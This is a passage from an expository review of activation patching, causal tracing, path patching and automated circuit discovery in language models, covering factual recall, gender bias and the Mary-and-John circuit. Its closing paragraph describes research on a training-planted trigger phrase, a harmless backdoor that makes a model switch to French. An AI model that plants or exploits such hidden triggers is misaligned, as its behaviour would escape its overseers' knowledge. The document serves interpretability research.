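A single denoising patch measures the pure indirect effect of one activation for one pair of prompts. *Causal tracing* repeats the patch at every layer and token position, which produces a map of where the effect travels. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where GPT models recall facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", with the answer "Seattle", the procedure is:

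1. Save all the activations from the clean run.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", run the model again, and record the probability of "Seattle". This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and one position with its clean value.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position, then average the grids over many prompts.

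Each cell of the grid is then the PIE of one state, measured in probability. Filling the grid for a 48-layer model and a ten-token prompt takes 480 patched runs. Prompts differ in length, so researchers average over positions that play the same role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt.

Some cells have high values by construction. Restoring the final layer at the last position always recovers the clean output, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes the corruption. The cells in between are informative, but a high value there doesn't mean the computation happened there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in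 the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", so the trace finds where the information is combined but misses the steps that brought it there.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Two years before Meng and colleagues, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study how GPT-2 associates professions with genders. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here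 is about 93.

In one set of experiments, the mediators were single neurons (single dimensions of the hidden state) at the profession word. Vig and colleagues ran the model on the "nurse" sentence, gave a neuron the value it has in the "man" sentence, and measured the ratio again. They did this for 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. A second set used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights of each head. Patching the weights tests the effect of where a head attends, while patching a head's output also tests the effect of the information it moves.

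The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads that a greedy search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons likewise matched the effect of patching all of them. Small sets can match the whole partly because many of the remaining components have the opposite effect. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the effect was not similarly concentrated in a few heads.

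Vig and colleagues also found that the effects for attention heads nearly add up. Patching all the heads at once gave an effect that differed from the sum of the separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. To explain the second result, they compared what this report calls the NIE and PIE for every head and sentence. Regressing one on the other gave a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. The interaction was therefore close to zero on average, but with an $R^2$ of 0.78 it could still be sizeable in individual cases. The test also covered only attention weights on one kind of sentence.

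The separate effects of neurons, by contrast, summed to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically, but part of the gap may come from the measure. If each neuron adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to the logarithm of the ratio, whatever the other neurons do, the separate effects sum to about $\sum_i \delta_i$, while the joint effect is $e^{\sum_i \delta_i} - 1$. A joint effect of 112.3 then corresponds to a shift of $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$ on the log scale, which isn't far from 4.0. Across the five GPT-2 models, the separate effects sum to between 2.1 and 6.8, and the joint effects correspond to log shifts between 4.6 and 5.4. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over many sentences, but neurons whose effects add up in logits could produce a gap of about this size.

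### Factual recall and its two sites

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. The average probability of the correct token was 27.0% on the clean prompts and 8.5% after they added noise to the subject, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They found two regions where restoring a state had a strong effect.

The late site, in the last layers at the last token, was expected. The early site was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle", well before the model gives its answer. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

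To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32.

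In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues froze the subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring the stream below them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference. This suggests that the early states matter because the middle MLP layers transform them into a form that later layers can use. They proposed that these MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

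Some facts departed from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", rather than the last token of the name. The best layer also differed between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose it separately for each fact, restoring a single state at the last subject token raised the probability of the answer to 19.5% on average, more than any fixed layer achieved. The general pattern also appeared in other models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first layers had a more visible role in these two.

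### Arithmetic and a control for the result

A trace of "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" would pick up both components that carry the numbers 25 and 7 and components that carry the answer, 32. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, separated the two by carefully choosing pairs of prompts. They mainly used GPT-J and put two solved examples of the same operation before each query. For each of the four basic operations and six ways of wording the question, they generated 50 pairs of prompts with different numbers.

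When the two prompts had different answers, the map had high values in the first MLP layer at the number tokens, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. A second set of pairs had the same answer, such as "25 and 7" and "14 and 18". Patching a component that carries only the answer should change little in these pairs. The early MLP layers and the attention layers remained in the map, but the late MLP layers at the last token almost disappeared. The late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%.

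Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where the late MLP layers produce information about the result. The late MLP share fell similarly when the answer was held fixed in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained for arithmetic. In GPT-J, it was also small on two tasks without arithmetic, at 8.7% for retrieving a number from the prompt and 4.2% for factual questions. The evidence was less clear for questions with three numbers. After fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B answered about 40% of these correctly and the late MLP share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, but the share was still 13.6% with the answer held fixed.

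The study also shows that two tasks can rely on different neurons in the same layer. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 19 of GPT-J by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of these neurons. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, about the overlap expected by chance. Measuring effects only by whole layer would show an effect at layer 19 for all three tasks.

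### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers have used at least six kinds of replacement. The first two in the table corrupt the prompt, and the others usually overwrite a component during a clean run.

| Replacement | How researchers obtain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add random numbers to the embeddings of the important tokens | The result depends on the amount of noise |
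| Swapped tokens | Run a similar prompt that has a different answer | The map shows only what differs between the prompts |
| Zero | Set the activation to zero | Zero has no special meaning for most components |
| Dataset mean | Average the activation over many prompts | The average may match no actual prompt |
| Resampled value | Copy the activation from a randomly drawn prompt | Many properties of the prompt change at once |
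| Optimal constant | Search for the fixed value that damages the model's predictions least | Each component needs its own search |

Replacing a component's value with zero or the mean can harm the output for reasons unrelated to the information the component normally supplies. The optimal constant is the one that does the least harm, so it removes as much of this extra damage as any constant can.

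Zeroing an activation affects the output if the activation matters for any reason. Patching in an activation from an altered prompt lets the researcher choose which reason to test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre traces how the model recalls the location. Translating the prompt into Italian traces how the model handles the language, though it may use the same components to recall the fact. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which attribute the model looks up. Each pair of prompts identifies a different set of components and misses any that are necessary on both prompts but do the same thing on each.

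In the Mary-and-John task, a small change to the prompt can determine which information is traced. The original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is Mary, the first name. Replacing only the second "John" with "Mary" makes the answer John, the second name, so this pair of prompts traces both the identity of the right name and its position. Reversing the first two names as well gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to John but keeps it in first position. A head that tracks only the position of the right name would therefore have an effect with the first pair but not the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends small changes like these for exploring a model, and a wider range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

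Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and swapped tokens identify the same internal states. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. They reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible with swapped tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, because swapped tokens gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

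The methods also disagreed about individual heads in the Mary-and-John task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the measure, swapping tokens detected one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output, while adding noise detected none. Adding noise detected one of the two heads that respond to a repeated name, while swapping tokens detected neither. Adding noise also gave a negative score to a first-layer head that normally helps, perhaps because the noise disrupts the head's own processing ("When the patched state is one the model never reaches"). Among the main head types, every head that either method detected belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand, but both methods missed much of that circuit.

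The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. With a third of that, the total effect was too small for a useful trace. Within the range that worked, their map kept roughly the same shape when they drew the noise from other distributions or also corrupted the token after the subject. So the early site doesn't depend on one particular kind of noise, but Zhang and Nanda's comparison shows that its prominence depends on using noise.

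### Measures and windows

Researchers also have to choose how to score the output. Besides probability and the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda tested the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The effect of a patch is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}),$$

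which is positive if the patch brings the whole output closer to the clean run. This measure needs no choice of a competing answer, but it also counts changes in words that have nothing to do with the task.

Vig et al. and Stolfo et al. measured effects as relative changes, which have no upper limit. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 10% is a relative change of 99, while raising it from 10% to 50% is a relative change of 4. A few prompts where the answer was initially very unlikely can therefore dominate an average. In Vig et al.'s data for GPT-2 small, the total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Both teams repeated their analyses with other measures and reached the same main conclusions, although Vig et al. found the effects less concentrated with some of those measures.

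Restoring several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did, also changes the map. Zhang and Nanda found that this gave more pronounced peaks than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. A window of layers can reveal a contribution that builds up over several layers and is too small to see in any one of them, but it locates the effect less precisely. Meng and colleagues' MLP peak "at layer 17" comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so it doesn't single out layer 17.

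### Looking for sets of components

A window tests neighbouring components together, but the components that matter jointly need not be neighbours. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches for the set of a given size with the largest joint effect. Testing every set is infeasible, since there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining component at each step, is feasible but slow.

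Their method gives each component $i$ a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the component computes as usual, at 1 it takes its value from the other prompt, and in between it takes a mixture. If $\ell(m)$ is the average effect of the mixture, they use gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i).$$

The first term rewards a large effect, the second keeps the set small, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The method then rounds the weights to get a definite set. It was 229 times faster than greedy search for the attention heads of GPT-2 medium on one gender-bias dataset, with nearly the same result.

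Yan and colleagues compared these sets with sets built from a single-site scan, by ranking components by their separate effects and taking the top ones. For attention heads in the GPT-2 models, the improvement over ranking was modest. With 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the effect was 0.191 with ranking, 0.203 with joint search and 0.208 with greedy search. This fits Vig and colleagues' finding that the effects of heads nearly add up. In Llama 3.2 1B, on the same data, going from 10% to 40% of the heads lowered the effect from 0.450 to 0.366 with ranking but raised it from 0.366 to 2.449 with joint search. Ranking did better for the smallest set, so joint search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

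The differences were much larger for neurons. When up to 15% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were patched, those chosen by ranking had an effect of 141 on the professions data, and those chosen by joint search had an effect of 8,655. Patching all the neurons, which is equivalent to giving the model the other prompt, has an effect of about 112. Even on a log scale, the neurons chosen by joint search shifted the output nearly twice as far as the whole set did. In GPT-2 medium, 5% of the neurons produced an effect of 68 million.

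These figures show that ranking neurons by their separate effects can miss powerful combinations. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally handles gender, because the search includes neurons that push towards "he" and leaves out those that push against it, which makes the output more extreme than either natural prompt does. Yan and colleagues note that one can also search for the smallest set of neurons that reaches a target. This suits tracing better, because the target can be the effect of actually changing the prompt.

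They also tried the method on a task where the output has to follow one change and ignore another. Given "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", the patched components should carry over new values of the variables but not a new operation. The search treated each MLP layer as one component and found a set of ten components in LLaMA 13B: eight heads in layers 11 to 21, and MLP layers 5 and 6. Patching one component at a time would score each separately, but wouldn't test whether the ten together are enough.

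### Where a fact is carried and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used their map to decide where to change the model. If the middle MLP layers recall facts, they reasoned, it should be possible to replace a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory. The layer's activation for a subject, $k$, acts as a key, and $Wk$ is the value it retrieves. To make the key retrieve a new value $v$, ROME replaces $W$ with

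$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys usually vary, and using it limits the edit's effect on other facts. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

This success seemed to support the trace, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the two had little to do with each other. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, traced each one, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time. If the trace shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the probability of the false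 answer, $o_{\text{false}}$, it achieved,

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation with the success of the edit, at −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits, but edits in this range still worked well.

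This result is limited because nearly all the edits worked, which left little variation for the trace to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. For these goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for the trace to explain, yet the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. It contributed most clearly when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which is the goal closest to the tracing experiment itself.

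Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions, so the traces need not be wrong. A trace finds the activations that carry information about a fact during a particular run. Editing requires a place where new weights can change the answer, which need not be where the original information entered the residual stream. Since every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that it would be surprising if true, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages its performance.

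Unlike an activation patch, ROME also changes the equations of the causal graph, and the change applies to every later prompt. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the traced location is correct, and a small tracing effect at an easily edited layer doesn't refute the trace. This matters beyond factual recall because researchers have often used edits to validate claims about which components are responsible for a behaviour.

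Tracing may still help in choosing which token to edit. On average, ROME works better when it optimises the new value at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, which matches the location of the early site. Hase and colleagues accept this as a contribution of tracing, but note that the comparison uses averages. It doesn't test whether the trace for an individual fact, such as the peak at "Windows" in "Windows Media Player", predicts the best token to edit for that fact.

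## Tracing the connections between components

Causal tracing found two important sites for factual recall, one at the subject and one at the end of the prompt, but did not test how information gets from one to the other. Patching a whole activation can't isolate the route, because the change reaches every later component that reads the residual stream. If patching a head in layer 3 lowers the logit difference, the head may affect the logits directly, or it may affect them through a head in layer 7 whose output is used by another in layer 9. Researchers therefore began to patch individual connections, also called *edges*, by changing one component's output in the input to one later component and leaving it unchanged for the others.

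Suppose a component outputs $s$, a later one outputs $p = 1 - s$, and the model's output is $y = s + p$. In the clean run $s$ is 1, and in the corrupted run it is 0. Patching the corrupted $s$ into the clean run leaves $y$ at 1, so the first component seems not to matter. But if we hold $p$ at its clean value of 0, the same patch lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. The direct route and the route through $p$ have equal and opposite effects, and patching the whole activation measures only their sum.

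### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* in their study of the Mary-and-John task. The method changes a *sender*, usually one attention head, and lets the change arrive only at a chosen *receiver*. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of some later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save all the activations.
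2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, but let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Everything after it recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run, and average over at least 200 pairs of prompts.

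Suppose the sender is in layer 7 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9. In step 2, the heads in layer 8 keep their clean outputs, so the change can't reach layer 9 through them. It can still pass through the MLP layers in between, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes paths through MLPs. In step 4, the layer 9 head computes a new attention pattern from the altered query, and the heads in layers 10 and 11 recompute their outputs from the result. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no heads come after it, and the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

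This is noising restricted to one route, so it measures a path-specific version of the NIE. Like ordinary noising, it shows no effect when applied to a single input of an OR gate.

Step 2 fixes part of the computational regime by freezing heads at their clean attention patterns and outputs, both of which the changed sender would normally alter. The result measures a path-specific effect exactly. Interpreting it as the connection's role in the untouched model requires two assumptions. The first is that the MLP layers and normalisation process a stream with one corrupted output among clean ones as they would a natural stream. The second is that the receiver uses the sender's output in the same way whether or not the frozen heads also change. When the model runs on the corrupted prompt, the sender and those heads all change together.

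### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads by starting at the logits and repeating path patching with earlier and earlier receivers. Their corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token, "to", greatly lowered the logit difference when the final residual stream was the receiver. These *name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through each head's output weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These *negative name-mover heads* also attend to names but lower the score of the name they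 attend to. The researchers speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.

The researchers next chose the name movers' queries as the receiver, since queries determine where the heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect. Patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so the researchers named them *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John).

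What do these heads write? Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from prompts with different names, a different order of names, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the correct position of the first "John" and −1 if they carry that of "Mary". $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if they carry the name "John", 0 for a random name and −1 for "Mary". The name movers therefore avoid a position more strongly than they avoid a name, and the two signals nearly add up.

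The researchers then used the S-inhibition heads' value inputs as the receiver and found two types of heads at the second "John". *Duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John", and *induction heads* attend to "went", the token after it. Path patching into the induction heads' keys showed that they find "went" through *previous-token heads*, which mark it as following a "John". Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" again, but later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when only the name was changed.

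| Type | Heads | Active at | Reads from | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the name appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the name appeared before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" and its position |
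| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | names, differing by head | mostly copies of names, once the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the backup heads only when they ablated the three name movers and repeated the first experiment (see "When later components compensate for an ablation"). The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but ablating all of those layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The heads therefore need MLP layers, but it is still unknown what those layers do.

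One test of the circuit used only unpatched runs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the correct prediction is still useful support because it doesn't depend on how the model processes a patched state.

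### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts built from the same template. They treated a head at two token positions as two separate nodes, and by this count the circuit contains 1.1% of the nodes. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. For a set $K$ of nodes in the circuit, $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the model with $K$ ablated too. They proposed three criteria:

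- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small, so the circuit performs the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so no node is superfluous.

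Completeness is needed because models can contain redundant circuits. If a model has two identical circuits and either can produce the answer, one of them alone is perfectly faithful. Ablating that one reveals the omission, because the full model can still produce the answer but the supposed circuit can't.

The published circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. It passed the completeness test for random sets and for whole types of heads, but a greedy search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. These sets mixed several types of heads, and the researchers could not explain them. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$. Backup head 9.0 changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41, after all the name movers and negative heads were ablated.

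Faithfulness was a poor measure of which circuit was better. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, although random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to find a circuit in Gemma-2-2B that even outperformed the full model, apparently because heads outside the circuit suppress the right answer.

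The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. That test leaves connections between the circuit's heads intact, even those the proposed explanation doesn't include.

### Testing a whole set of paths

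Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to a residual stream. Writing out the whole computation, with a separate copy of the input for each path, gives

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

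If all four copies are the same prompt, this is the ordinary output. Setting just $x_3$ to the corrupted prompt changes only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The researcher computes $f_0$ twice, so that it has a corrupted value for $f_1$ and a clean value for the output at the same time, as a recanting witness would have to.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The researcher gives the clean prompt to these paths and another prompt to all the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. The average change in the output is the *average unexplained effect* (AUE). The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$, where the average total effect (ATE) is the average change when every path gets the other prompt.

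Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On the usual account, an induction head finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. The corresponding paths explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed to predicting real text. The proportion rose to 48.6% when the researchers included paths in which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position, and to 55.2% when they also allowed matches on up to three recent tokens. One of the heads also raises the score of tokens that appeared earlier, whether or not the preceding token matches, and including the paths for this behavior brought the proportion to 73.5%.

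Unlike the faithfulness score of the Mary-and-John circuit, AUE takes the size of the error on each prompt before averaging, so a prompt where the circuit does too well can't cancel one where it does too badly. But AUE still measures sufficiency, so if several identical components decide an output by majority vote, any set containing a majority counts as a full explanation. The average can also hide a few prompts with large errors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest studying such prompts separately because the model may be using a different mechanism for them.

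### Automating the search

Since every component feeds every later one, GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, according to *MechRL* (2026). Testing them by hand is impractical, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote an algorithm called ACDC that does it automatically. It begins with the full graph $G$ as its current circuit $H$ and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries replacing what arrives along one incoming edge with the value from the corrupted run. If $H'$ is the circuit without that edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

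$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Each KL divergence here compares the full model's predictions with a circuit's, and a higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

Removed edges stay corrupted, so the background changes as the search goes on. At an OR gate with two inputs, ACDC removes the first edge it tests, because the other input still activates the gate, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the outcome in one of their experiments.

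ACDC works well in some cases. Other researchers had already traced by hand how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in their published circuit, and recovered all five types of component. On the Mary-and-John task, it found nine heads in eight minutes, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported. It missed the negative name movers at that threshold, and lowering the threshold enough to include them also brought in many heads outside the 26.

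ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separates the edges of the published Mary-and-John circuit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.869 with corrupted activations and KL divergence. Replacing KL divergence with logit difference lowered the score to 0.589, while keeping KL divergence but replacing the corrupted activations with zeros lowered it to 0.539. The published circuit is itself imperfect, so a disagreement with it isn't necessarily ACDC's mistake.

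The circuit's size depends on how closely it has to match the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested a standard model on the same task and found that 1,000 edges were enough for 85% faithfulness, but 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000. That study ranked edges with a faster approximation based on gradients ("Methods that hold part of the computation fixed"). A diagram with a few dozen edges may therefore summarise the strongest connections well but leave out thousands of weaker ones that produce the rest of the behaviour.

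### Attention knockout and the recall of facts

A coarser method tracks information between token positions without identifying individual heads. Only attention moves information from one position to another, so blocking attention between two positions tests whether the model needs a direct transfer between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues called this *attention knockout* in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). In every head of a layer, they set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero.

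The other attention weights must still sum to one, so they increase when a position is blocked. If a head had placed 0.6 of its attention on the blocked position, its weights on the remaining positions grow by a factor of 2.5. Knockout therefore removes one input and amplifies others, whereas path patching replaces an input with its value from another prompt.

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 facts that each model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They stopped the last position from reading either the subject or the rest of the prompt, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The effect of blocking the other words still peaked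 in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject when the subject came later in the sentence.

With further experiments, they arrived at an account in three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add information about the subject at its last token. The researchers converted the vector there into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at this position cut that share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.
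2. **Relation.** The last position reads the words that specify the relation, such as "is owned by".
3. **Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers reads the enriched subject and writes the answer at the last position. For 68.2% of the facts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. For MLP layers the figure was 31.3%.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers recall the fact and attention copies it. Geva and colleagues give attention a larger role, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before an attention layer raised it to first. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head also linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Some of the knowledge may therefore be in the attention weights.

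This account has limits. Information can move to a third position before the blocked layers and reach the final position from there, which is why the researchers blocked several layers at once. Converting intermediate vectors into vocabulary tokens is also approximate, especially in early layers. The results also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token.

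### A signal that crosses the middle layers unaided

In the graph that path patching uses, an early head can connect directly to the last MLP layer, because the residual stream carries the head's output forward even if no component in between processes it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a signal that seems to travel this way in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during training. The trigger, a three-word Latin phrase nine tokens long, makes the model switch from English to French.

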